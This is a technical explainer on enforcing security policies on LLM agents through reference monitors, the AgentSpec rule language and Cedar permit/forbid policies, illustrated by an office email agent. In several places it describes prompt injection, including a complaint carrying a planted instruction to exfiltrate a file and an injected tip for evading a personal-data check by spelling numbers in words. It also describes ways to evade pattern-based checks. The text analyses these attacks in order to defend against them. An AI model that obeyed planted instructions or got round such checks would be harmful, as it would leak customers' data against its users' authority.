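# Rule languages and Markov logic networks for enforcing security and authorisation policies on LLM agents

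## What enforcing a policy on an LLM agent involves

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks by acting on other software. It can read files, query databases, send messages or run code by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function outside the model. A policy states which tool calls the agent may make, which it may not, and which it may make only under certain conditions. Enforcing the policy means preventing forbidden calls from running, whatever text the model generates.

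Two kinds of technique try to enforce a policy from outside the model. In the first, someone writes the policy in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one purpose, and software checks the rules before each call. Examples are AgentSpec, whose rules respond to events in the agent's run, and Cedar, a language for permissions. The second is probabilistic logic, mainly the Markov logic network, in which rules have weights and the decision is based on a probability. With either technique, the software must be able to stop a call at some point in the agent's run, and that point limits what any policy language can achieve.

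### The agent loop

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formalises an agent's run as a loop. At each step, the program assembles a context from the user's prompt, the trajectory (earlier actions and their results) and any memory from earlier sessions. The model uses this context to generate an action, usually a tool call with its arguments. The environment runs the call and returns an observation, such as the text of a file, which the program adds to the trajectory before the next step. In symbols, aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ), which means that the action aₜ at step t is sampled from a probability distribution that the model f computes from the prompt p, the trajectory Trₜ₋₁ and the memory Mₜ. The same context can therefore lead to different calls on different runs.

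Suppose an office agent can read files, summarise them and send email, and its policy forbids sending customers' personal data to an outside address unless the user approved that message. An employee asks the agent to send a packaging supplier a summary of last month's complaints. The agent reads the complaints file, writes a summary and calls the email tool with the supplier's address. If the summary still contains customers' names and phone numbers, the call breaks the policy, even though nobody meant any harm.

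Reading, summarising and sending each require a separate decision about permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examines a similar assistant and points out that access to a document need not include authority to send it. The paper adds that a hosted processing service receives the data as soon as the agent uses the service. The office policy covers only email addresses, so it would miss such a disclosure.

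### Prompt injection and policies in the prompt

The user's request, the complaints file and the output of every tool reach the model as text in one context. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in data the agent reads so that the agent acts for them. A customer could end a complaint with a line telling the assistant to send the whole file to a given address "for verification".

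Siu and colleagues class this as an attack because of its context. The agent follows an instruction from a source without authority, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They call this indirect injection and reserve "direct" for a user whose own input conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. The same email would be legitimate if the employee had asked for it, so a filter that checks only wording will either block honest requests or let planted ones through. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore treat injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which planted text uses the authority of the user for whom the agent acts. Zhou and Zhang note that a retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but that its presence in the agent's context does not authorise further disclosure.

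Writing a policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places at the start of the context, does not enforce it. The policy becomes part of the text on which the model's distribution over actions depends, so it may well make a forbidden call less likely. But if the model still generates one, nothing stops the call from reaching the tool. Training has the same limitation. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) observes that alignment changes how a model tends to behave but guarantees no individual output. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) counts prompting and alignment tuning among heuristic defences that reduce common attacks but cannot guarantee compliance.

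Uchibeke also reports results from a live testbed with a $5,000 bounty, which recorded 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, checked outside the model, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, develops the system, so the result deserves some caution. The two conditions also differ in how much the policy allows, so the figures do not isolate the effect of moving one fixed rule out of the prompt. A restrictive policy can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing many calls that users want, so the rate is hard to interpret without a count of wrongly refused calls.

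### Authorisation and its predicates

Authorisation is the decision whether a party may perform a particular action on a particular resource now. Surapani and colleagues separate it from authentication, which establishes who is asking. The office agent can hold a valid email credential and still lack the authority to send this summary to this supplier.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as "sales assistant". A role alone can't decide the office case, because the answer also depends on the recipient, the content and the user's approval. Attribute-based access control suits it better because it bases the decision on attributes of the party, the resource, the action and the circumstances. An attribute-based policy can block a call if it sends email, the recipient is outside the company, the message contains customers' personal data, and the user has not approved it.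 Each of these conditions is a predicate, which is true or false of a given action or state. Evaluating a predicate means determining whether it is true, and software can do this much more reliably for some of the four than for others.

| Predicate | How software can evaluate it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call sends email | Compare the tool's name with a list | A shell tool can send email too |
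| The recipient is outside the company | Compare the address with the company's domains | An inside address forwards mail outside |
| The message contains customers' personal data | Search for patterns, or run a classifier or an LLM | A paraphrase escapes notice, or harmless text looks personal |
| The user approved that message | Look up a stored approval | The text or recipient changed after the approval |

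Two kinds of error can result. A false permission lets through an action that the policy forbids. For example, the summary describes "the dentist in Leiden who ordered twice in March", the classifier finds no name in it, and the email leaves without approval. A false denial blocks an action that the policy allows, such as emailing a summary that contains only totals, which the classifier flags because the source file is full of names. Most of these errors come from the personal-data predicate. The other predicates can also fail, but mainly because of gaps in a list or record, which an administrator can find and fill.

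### The reference monitor

The component that makes such decisions binding predates LLMs by half a century. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine and had to assume that some of them were hostile and could run their own programs. The study proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test it and be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

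In the Honeywell operating system GCOS III, most of the supervisor ran with memory checks suspended, which broke the rule that the monitor must always be invoked. Anderson argued that counting the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. The same problem arises if a second LLM has to approve each call. The LLM could be placed to check every call, but nobody can test it thoroughly enough to know how it will respond to every input.

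For an LLM agent, the reference monitor is a component outside the agent that checks every tool call before it runs and that the agent cannot bypass. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe it as working in a cycle over a state s, which holds the policy-relevant facts recorded so far. For the office agent, these would include which files it has read, which of those files hold customer data, and which messages the user has approved.

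1. Intercept. The model generates a call t, here an email to the supplier, and the monitor suspends it.
2. Project. The monitor computes s′ = Δ(s, t), the state that would hold if the call ran. In s′ the supplier has text derived from the complaints file, and no approval is on record.
3. Evaluate. A policy predicate maps s′ to Allow or Block.
4. Run or block. On Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. On Block, the monitor discards s′, keeps s and returns a structured message, so that the agent can try something else, such as removing the names or asking the user.

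The projection matters because a sent email cannot be recalled. Its accuracy depends on Δ, the monitor's description of what each tool does. If the email tool silently copies every message to a mailing list and Δ omits this, the monitor will approve a projected state that differs from the one the tool actually produces.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume a strong attacker who can influence the agent's instructions and data, may be the user, and knows the tools and the policy. They also assume that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor or edit the policy. Operators have to ensure that this second assumption holds. If an office agent's file tool can overwrite the policy file, the agent does not have a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

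### Default deny and the conditions on a decision

Some calls will not be covered by any rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, a principle now usually called default deny. It reasons that a legitimate user will complain if a designer forgets to grant access, whereas normal use may never reveal that a designer forgot to forbid something. If the office agent gains a new tool that creates public links to files, default deny keeps the tool unusable until someone writes a permission for it.

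A related rule, failing closed, is that the monitor refuses a call when it cannot run a check because the policy service is down or the policy is missing. The office policy shows how the two rules connect. Written as a prohibition, it blocks a message only if the classifier finds personal data, so the message goes through if the classifier times out. Written as a permission, it allows an outside email only if the email is free of personal data or the user approved it, so the monitor refuses an unapproved email if the classifier returns nothing.

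Uchibeke gathers such requirements into a definition. A pre-action authorisation function takes a tool call, the agent's credential (its identity, capabilities and limits) and a policy. It returns a decision to allow, deny or escalate to a person, together with a log entry. It must meet five conditions:

- Determinism: the same inputs always give the same decision, with no model inference in the evaluation.
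- Completeness: every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
- Failing closed: an invalid, expired or suspended credential, or an unavailable policy, leads to denial.
- Non-bypassability: the call cannot run unless the decision is to allow it.
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed record of the call, the credential, the policy and the outcome.

Uchibeke's algorithm is deterministic because its conditions only compare values and test membership in finite sets, without loops, recursion or outside state. The published example of a credential, however, includes a daily spending cap and a limit of 60 calls a minute. Both depend on earlier calls, so the decision is deterministic only if the running totals count as inputs. Deterministic enforcement, then, means that the same recorded facts and the same policy always give the same decision, with no model inference in the decision step. It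 does not ensure that the recorded facts are right. If a classifier has wrongly recorded "no personal data", the function will permit the dentist's details to leave every time.

The algorithm applies default deny only to capabilities. It refuses any capability that the credential does not list, but it allows a call to a listed capability unless a rule forbids it, so it accepts any value for an argument that no rule covers. The specification includes escalation to a person, which the office policy's approval clause needs, but the reference implementation does not yet support it.

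Whether an agent can bypass the check depends on the platform, not on the function that performs the check. Uchibeke assumes that the agent framework invokes the check before every tool call, and the system does not defend against a compromised framework. It also does not cover content-level attacks, because it evaluates actions. A policy about personal data therefore needs another component to inspect the message and report whether it contains such data.

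### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor has access to the run so far and the proposed next step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows how this limits mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would violate the policy. Such a mechanism must evaluate each run without information about other possible runs. It cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before then. It must also detect any violation after a finite number of steps.

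Policies that meet these constraints are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set of runs Γ is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ has a finite beginning σ[..i] such that, for every continuation τ, the run σ[..i]τ is also outside Γ. Schneider proved that no monitor of this class can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" because it cannot stop time from passing. Returning an error to the agent instead of ending the run does not let a monitor enforce more policies.

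Access control is a safety property because a single unacceptable operation violates it. A duty to answer every customer eventually is not a safety property, because a reply could always still come. Restrictions on information flow are not safety properties either, because they depend on more than the run that took place. Whether an email reveals that a particular customer complained depends on what the email would have said if she had not.

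A monitor cannot exactly enforce the office policy if it is read as a ban on any flow of personal information. Schneider notes that monitors claimed to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies its absence. His example is a two-state automaton that allows every operation until the program reads a file, and from then on rejects every send operation. Applied to the office agent, this would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job. A less strict policy could use provenance, the record of which earlier messages and tool results a piece of data depends on. It would block any outside email that depends on a customer file unless the user approved the email. This policy is a safety property, though it would still wrongly block the summary made of totals. The monitor can enforce it only if it recognises every operation that sends data. Schneider warns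 that there may be many such operations, some buried deep in the system, and the policy's author has to find them all.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that the policies a monitor can enforce also depend on how it may respond to a violation. A monitor is sound if the actions it lets through always obey the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey. A false permission is therefore a failure of soundness, and a false denial a failure of transparency. The paper's truncation automaton can only accept an action or halt the program, and apart from corner cases it enforces just the safety properties. Its edit automaton can also suppress an action or insert one of its own, and so replace one action with another.

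An edit automaton can hold actions back while letting the program proceed as though they had happened, then release them once the sequence turns out to be valid, much as a database commits a transaction. It can therefore enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. These include every safety property and some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a company might require an entry in a disclosure register after each outside email. The run violates this policy between the email and the entry, but the next step can repair the violation. A truncation automaton would have to stop the run at the email, whereas an edit automaton holds the email until the agent writes the entry and then releases both.

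Ligatti and colleagues use email as an example of this method's limits. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it and then decide that the message was never sent. The office agent's monitor can hold an email while it asks the user for approval, but once the next step of the task needs the supplier's reply, it has to decide whether to send the email using the information it already has.

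## Rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small rule language that software can enforce while an agent runs. Each rule names an event, the conditions under which that event counts as a violation, and the response. The authors tested the language on agents that write code, handle household objects and drive cars. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the proceedings of the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026 (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026). The conference version's abstract has the same headline figures as the preprint.

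### The parts of a rule

A rule opens with the word `rule` and a name, and closes with `end`. Between them stand three blocks: `trigger` names the event, `check` lists predicates, and `enforce` lists responses. Wang and colleagues wrote this one for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the robot is about to pour something, the software stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

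A rule is a triple r = (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P is a set of predicates and E is a sequence of enforcement functions. When η occurs, the agent violates the rule if every predicate in P is true of the user's input u and the trajectory τ. Because all the predicates must be true, a rule author who needs "or" has to write two rules or put the alternatives inside the code of one predicate.

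AgentSpec permits any action that violates no rule, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default. The pouring rule denies by default for one tool, because it blocks every target that is not on the list.

AgentSpec has three types of event. An action event occurs just before the agent runs a call, and a rule can name the tool being called. A state-change event occurs when the current state differs from the previous one. An `agent_finish` event occurs when the agent declares its task complete. Only an action event occurs early enough to stop an email from being sent. State-change events suit driving, where a rule may have to respond to rain or a pedestrian. Finish events suit duties that the agent must complete before its task ends. For example, a company that requires a register entry for each outside email could check for missing entries at that point and have the software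 write them.

A rule's author can choose among four responses:

| Response | Effect on the run |
|---|---|
| `stop` | A finish action replaces the pending action, and the task ends |
| `user_inspection` | The user decides: permission leaves the run unchanged, refusal ends the task |
| `invoke_action` | The software runs an action that the author chose in advance |
| `llm_self_examine` | The model receives a notice of the violation and plans a corrective action |

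AgentSpec works like the truncation automaton of Ligatti and colleagues when it uses only `stop`. Adding `invoke_action` gives it some of an edit automaton's power to insert actions.

The predicates are Python functions that return true or false. AgentSpec has no built-in definition of personal data or an outside address, so a developer supplies both. To detect file deletion by a code agent, for instance, Wang and colleagues suggest a function that looks for a command such as `os.system("rm")` in the code. A function can also examine earlier steps in the trajectory, although the rule has no block for stating that one event must precede another. Letting developers write the predicates makes the language widely applicable but its policies harder to review, because a reviewer must read every function a rule names as well as the rule itself.

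AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a framework for building agents. It intercepts the function that advances the agent loop and can intervene before an action, after the action returns an observation, and when the agent finishes. Wang and colleagues explain how developers could attach the same checks to Microsoft's AutoGen framework. For Apollo, a software stack for self-driving cars, AgentSpec translates rules into constraints on the car's motion planner.

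The check runs in the framework's loop, so it covers only the calls that pass through that loop and identifies them by the names the framework gives them. If the office agent can run Python, its code could send the summary by connecting directly to a mail server. LangChain would register a call to the Python interpreter, so a rule triggered by the email tool would not apply. The operator would have to write another rule for the interpreter or cut off its network access.

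### An email under the office policy

As an AgentSpec rule, the office policy on customers' personal data could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_customer_data
trigger
    send_email
check
    recipient_outside_company
    contains_customer_data
    !approved_by_user
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Suppose the agent's summary for the packaging supplier still includes names and phone numbers.

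1. The model generates a call to `send_email` with the supplier's address and the summary. AgentSpec intercepts the call before LangChain runs it.
2. The tool's name matches the trigger, so the software evaluates the predicates. One function compares the address with the company's domains and returns true. Another finds phone numbers in the text and returns true. The approval function looks for a stored approval of this text and recipient and returns false, which the exclamation mark turns into true.
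3. All three conditions hold, so the call violates the rule, and the software shows the pending message to the employee.
4. If she permits it, the trajectory stays as it was and the tool sends the email. If she refuses, a finish action ends the task.

The inspection requests approval of the final text and address, so it avoids relying on an approval given before the message changed. The approval predicate therefore only saves the employee from being asked again about a message she has already approved. The predicate would matter much more if the company chose `stop` as the response, because without it the rule would block every outside email containing personal data, even if the email had been approved.

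The employee's refusal ends the whole task, even if she objects only to two phone numbers and wants the rest of the summary sent. Only `llm_self_examine` lets the agent revise the message, as the monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues does after every block.

### Summaries and faulty predicates

The office rule checks the text of the message but not where the text came from. A paraphrase such as "the dentist in Leiden" makes the personal-data function return false, and a single false condition lets the call through without inspection.

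The author could replace the text search with a predicate over the trajectory that is true whenever an earlier step opened a customer file. Rewording would not defeat it, because the record of the read stays in the trajectory. But the employee would then have to answer a question about every later email to an outsider, including a summary of totals or a lunch reservation. The rule would resemble Schneider's automaton that forbids all sending after a read, except that it would prompt the employee instead of blocking the email. The predicate would also miss reads from earlier sessions if the agent keeps memory between them. If the agent read the file yesterday and saved notes on it, today's trajectory would start with no record of that read.

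One of Wang and colleagues' rules for their code agent has the same problem. It requires user inspection when a program both requests a web address outside an approved list and writes to an output. The two predicates check the source code separately and don't follow the fetched text through the program. A program that downloads an untrusted page and prints only the word "done" would satisfy both predicates. If the interpreter keeps variables between calls, an agent could download the page in one call and print it in another, and neither call would satisfy both. Wang and colleagues accept that data-flow analysis, which traces values through a program, would be more accurate, but they consider the source-level check a sufficient first safeguard.

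A rule that joins predicates with "and" also misses a violation whenever any one of the predicates misses it. Suppose all three conditions of the office rule hold, and the functions that check them detect this 99%, 90% and 99% of the time, with independent errors. The rule then catches 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 88%, of the violations. Adding a condition to spare users needless questions makes the rule apply to fewer calls, so it can only lower that figure.

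The formal semantics makes every predicate either true or false, so the developer must decide which value a crash or timeout should produce. In the office rule, the safe value depends on the predicate. The personal-data function should return true if it fails, so that the employee sees the message. The approval lookup should return false if it fails, because the rule negates its result and a mistaken "true" would let the email go out without inspection.

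### When two rules apply

A single call can violate several rules. In the formal semantics, the software applies every response of each activated rule to the trajectory. The agent then stops if the last action is a finish action and proceeds otherwise. The definition specifies the order of responses within a rule, but not the order in which rules are handled.

The order hardly matters for some combinations. Suppose the company is in a legal dispute with the supplier and adds a rule that stops all email to it. The employee may permit the message under the inspection rule, but `stop` still ends the task. In the reverse order, a finish action is already in place when the software asks her, and her permission does not remove it. The email stays unsent either way, though the software may have asked her needlessly.

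With other combinations, the result can depend on the order in which the software applies the actions. For example, another rule might respond to every outside email by invoking an action that writes an entry in the disclosure register. If the software applies `stop` first and then adds the entry, the entry is the last action in the trajectory, so under the literal definition the agent proceeds. If it adds the entry first, `stop` replaces it with a finish action and the task ends. Combining `user_inspection` with `llm_self_examine` causes a less obvious problem, because the employee approves one version of the message and the model then writes another.

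An implementation can avoid these results with a fixed priority, for example by letting `stop` override everything else and applying any rewriting before the user's inspection. Without one, adding a seemingly harmless logging rule may weaken an existing prohibition.

### Self-examination by the model

The response `llm_self_examine` lets the task continue. The software gives the model an observation stating which rule it violated, and the model plans a corrective action that should still serve the user's request. In principle, this works well for accidental violations. For example, a model told that its summary contains customer data can delete the phone numbers and send the rest.

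However, an AgentSpec rule can detect a violation deterministically and still rely on the model that generated the forbidden call to plan the correction. That model's context may still contain whatever misled it. For example, a customer's complaint could include a planted instruction to spell out phone numbers in words if a check flags them, and the violation notice would then prompt the model to try that. Uchibeke's definition of pre-action authorisation excludes model inference from the decision for reasons like this.

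Wang and colleagues describe a continuous process that re-evaluates the environment after each action until no rule is violated. But their formal definition goes straight from enforcement to execution, without checking the corrected call. Checking after the action would be adequate for a robot that has picked up the wrong cup, but too late for an email. To be safe, an implementation has to treat the corrected call as a new action event and apply all the rules to it again before running it.

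Even then, the model can try again after each rejection, with some information about what failed. If every rewording had a one-in-ten chance of getting past the personal-data function, and the chances were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A limit on retries, followed by `stop` or a question to the user, would reduce that probability.

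### Tests with hand-written rules

The code experiment used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 30 risky instructions for each of 25 types of vulnerability. One instruction is to add a destructive shortcut to a command shell configuration file. Wang and colleagues gave the instructions to an agent built on CodeAct, a framework in which the model acts by writing Python. They wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks. When a rule flagged a program, they played the role of the inspecting user and approved the program if it could do no harm.

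They report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. Their counts for the separate categories add up to these totals:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Risky instructions | 750 |
| Programs the agent tried to run | 422 |
| Programs the rules flagged | 333 |
| Flagged programs the authors passed as harmless | 58 |
| Flagged programs the authors refused | 275 |

The rules flagged 79% of the programs, well short of 90%. Part of the gap comes from two categories, a missing default case and a duplicate key in a list, in which the rules flagged none of the agent's 58 programs. The authors inspected these programs and found that they did not contain the fault the agent had been instructed to include. Without those two categories, the rate is 333 of 364, or 91%, which may explain the headline figure. Of the other 31 unflagged programs, 22 are in the side-channel vulnerability category,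 where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

The table also shows that some of the protection did not come from AgentSpec. Where the agent ran no code, the model had declined the instruction, so AgentSpec had nothing to prevent. The agent wrote no code for the "delete sensitive files" category, so the experiment did not test that rule. Where the rules did flag a program, researchers who knew the benchmark examined the code carefully and made the final decision. About one flagged program in six was harmless, including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from stored bytes). The `stop` action would have blocked all of these harmless programs. With inspection, however, a hurried user who sees many false alarms may begin to approve dangerous programs too.

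The experiment had no set of ordinary programming tasks, so the rate of false denials in normal use is unknown. It also was not a test on unseen cases. The authors mention the risk of overfitting and say they set aside nine-tenths of the risky data for testing, but the counts for the hand-written rules cover all 30 cases in each category.

SafeAgentBench, the benchmark for household robots, pairs hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop, with safe counterparts, such as pouring the water onto a houseplant. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the liquid and spill damage category, but between 15% and 79% of those in each of the other nine risk categories. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

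That is the most informative of the three experiments because it measures the drawbacks of the rules as well as their benefits. It also shows that a well-chosen predicate can cover many cases in a small world. Twelve rules covered 250 risky cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. In the laptop example, the agent could find the mug, fill it and pick it up, and AgentSpec intervened only before the final step. The rule needs the identity of one object and a list of the objects that may get wet, whereas the office agent could not use a comparable list to determine which sentences identify a customer.

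For driving, AgentSpec uses eight scenarios from FixDrive, an earlier project that repairs the behaviour of autonomous vehicles. In one, the car enters a junction on a red light, and in another it drives faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. AgentSpec reports full compliance with the traffic laws. However, the rules also came from FixDrive, and the predicates and predefined actions came from earlier work. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can express and apply good driving rules, but gives little evidence of how hard such rules are to find.

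The rule against collisions makes the software set new distances for following, yielding, overtaking and stopping when the state changes and a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. This suits a moving car because it adjusts the plan without ending the journey. Such rules are less relevant to an office agent, which cannot adjust a tool call after sending it.

The checks added little delay. Parsing a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the robot. The agents' average running times were 25.4 and 9.82 seconds, respectively. The predicates tested were simple functions that search source code or consult a list. A predicate that runs an LLM to look for personal data would take as long as the LLM does. The responses can also add delay, since inspection lasts until the user answers and self-examination needs another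 generation from the model.

### Rules written by OpenAI o1

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write them. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, and three sample rules with their predicate functions. For the code agent and the robot, they added a tenth of the risky cases as examples and kept the rest for testing. They gave it no example cases for driving, which had only eight scenarios.

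The rules identified 87.26% of the risky code. For the robot, the reported precision was 95.56% and the recall was 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of flagged cases that were risky, and recall the share of risky cases that the rules flagged. If the terms have their usual meanings here, the rules missed 29% of the hazards, which would be a poor result for a safety mechanism.

The detailed account in the preprint does not quite fit those labels. The authors describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which is the usual definition of recall. They say they could measure the 70.96% because the benchmark includes safe counterparts, which would make sense for precision. If that description is right, the rules missed about 4% of the hazards, and 29% of their interventions fell on safe tasks. But the authors then interpret the lower figure as a sign of missed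 hazards, which agrees with the labels. The conference abstract keeps the same labels, and readers can't tell from these numbers which figure reflects false permissions and which reflects false denials.

In the authors' examples, o1 made errors of both kinds. Its rule about lighted candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle. Another rule did not count a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. When asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The authors attribute this last error to the vague requirement and recommend more precise wording.

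In driving, the generated rules prevented five of the eight violations. They failed in the two traffic-light scenarios, where the rule did not specify the right behaviour at the lights, and in the scenario with fog or rain, where it limited the speed in the fast lane only. Counting only prevented violations also hides how crude some of the successful rules were. To prevent collisions, o1's rule stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the car's distances and lets it stop smoothly, follow or overtake.

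### Attackers who know the rules

The risky requests in RedCode-Exec are explicit, and the agent either follows them or declines. None of the three experiments included an attacker who had read the rules and tried to get around them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rules, which is sensible for any policy that many employees or customers can probe.

Against such an attacker, a predicate that searches for familiar patterns is the weakest part of the system. A function that looks for `os.system("rm")` will miss a program that deletes the same files through another Python library or assembles the command from fragments at runtime. The attacker can test variants privately until one gets through, and because the function always returns the same answer for the same code, that variant will keep working. The 87% and 90% detection rates were measured on undisguised programs,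 so they can't be applied to this setting.

Wang and colleagues review several attacks on agents, including poisoned memory, planted web content and prompts that produce harmful database queries. They state that AgentSpec can specify properties to defend against these attacks, but their experiments did not test any such defence. They also describe triggers for personal assistants, but ran no experiments in that domain. There is therefore no measurement of how often an injected instruction would get past a rule like the one above for the office agent.

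Some rules would be harder to evade than others. If the email rule required the employee to inspect every message to an outside address, an attacker could not avoid inspection by rewording the message. The attacker would have to find an inside address that forwards mail or another tool that sends it, or else write a message that the employee approves. The drawback is that she would also have to inspect every legitimate message to a supplier.

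## Permission languages for single tool calls

AgentSpec lets a call run unless it violates a rule, whereas a permission language denies calls by default. It is a form of attribute-based access control whose attributes include the tool the agent requests and the arguments it supplies.

### Permit and forbid in Cedar

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar so that programmers could keep permissions in separate policies instead of scattering them through an application's code. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) define a request by its principal (the party asking), its action, its resource and a context that holds other facts, such as the time. A policy begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope then limits the principals, actions and resources it applies to, and optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions.

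Cedar evaluates the policies relevant to a request. It returns Allow if the request satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and Deny otherwise.

The order of the policies cannot matter, because the formula depends only on which policies are in S, and evaluating one policy does not change the inputs to another. In AgentSpec's formal semantics, by contrast, a logging rule applied after a `stop` can undo it. Cedar avoids such conflicts partly because it returns only a decision and leaves the surrounding application to ask the user or suggest another step.

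Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved that Cedar denies requests by default and that forbid rules override permit rules. Working on the proofs exposed several bugs. The proofs don't cover the production code, which is written in Rust, so the team also runs both versions on random inputs and compares the results. By 2024, this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. In the team's own speed tests, Cedar decided requests at least 28 times faster than OpenFGA and 42 times faster than Rego, two other open-source authorisation languages.

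### Three calls under the office policy

In Cedar style, the office policy on customers' personal data could look like this, with an added ban on email to a courier firm that is suing the company:

```
// P1: approved email, or email without customer data
permit (
  principal is Office::Employee,
  action == Office::Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.userApproved || context.noCustomerData };

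// P2: email within the company
permit (
  principal is Office::Employee,
  action == Office::Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.recipientDomain == "ourfirm.example" };

// F1: no email to the courier
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Office::Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.recipientDomain == "courier.example" };
```

The principal is the employee for whom the agent acts. Cedar can compare strings and numbers, but it cannot run a classifier or look up an approval, so other software has to put the classifier's result and the approval status into the context. That software must not copy these values from the model's arguments. If `userApproved` were an argument of the email tool, the model could set it to true.

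| Call | Satisfied policies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with phone numbers to the packaging supplier, not approved | None | Deny |
| The same summary after the employee approves it | P1 | Allow |
| Summary of totals to the courier | P1 and F1 | Deny |

No statement forbids the first call, and it fails only because nothing permits it. The third call would fail even if the employee had approved the message.

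A missing fact can block an action if a permit depends on it, or let one through if a forbid depends on it. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation. If the classifier times out, Cedar ignores P1, the only permit for an unapproved outside email, and denies the email. But if `recipientDomain` is missing, Cedar ignores the forbid F1, and an approved email to the courier goes out.

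The order of terms inside a condition can matter too. When an email is approved, Cedar stops at `userApproved` and never reads the missing classifier result. If the terms were reversed, the approved email would fail.

Cedar's validator catches many such errors before anyone uses the policy. It checks each policy against a schema, which lists the attributes that requests and stored objects have. It rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without checking that it is present. The guarantee holds only if the application sends requests that fit the schema. A policy author who doubts this could move the courier exception into an `unless` clause in every permit for email, so that an error would remove the permission instead of the prohibition.

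### The gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway sits between the agent and remote tools, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting models to tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything the policy doesn't permit. AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, claims that enforcement remains reliable however the developer builds the agent, because it happens outside the agent's code. That claim covers only traffic through the gateway, so a tool that the agent runs locally needs some other check.

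One of AWS's example policies permits a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items, excluding limited editions. The status comes from a signed login token, which AWS says the model can't manipulate, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. Cedar will reject a quantity of 30, but it can't check whether a quantity of 50 is what the customer ordered. If the tool places the order itself, the customer still has to buy 50 items to get the discount, but if it only applies a discount to an existing order, the model could get one approved by supplying a false number.

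The gateway also uses Cedar to find tools that the policy would always deny and omits them from the list it gives the agent. This mainly reduces futile calls. AWS claims that it also eliminates a class of risk because an agent cannot call a tool it does not know about, but planted text could still give the agent the tool's name, so the protection comes from denying the call.

AWS also states that identical requests always receive the same decision, regardless of system state. For this to hold, the current date must count as an input, like the running totals in Uchibeke's credential, because one of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. AWS offers design arguments and examples but reports no rates for attacks stopped or legitimate tasks blocked.

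### What analysis can prove about a policy set

A test checks one request at a time, while automated analysis can cover every request that fits the schema. To compare two policy sets, Cedar's compiler translates them into a logical formula that has a solution only if the two sets decide some request differently. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, then either finds a solution, which the analysis turns into a concrete example, or proves that none exists.

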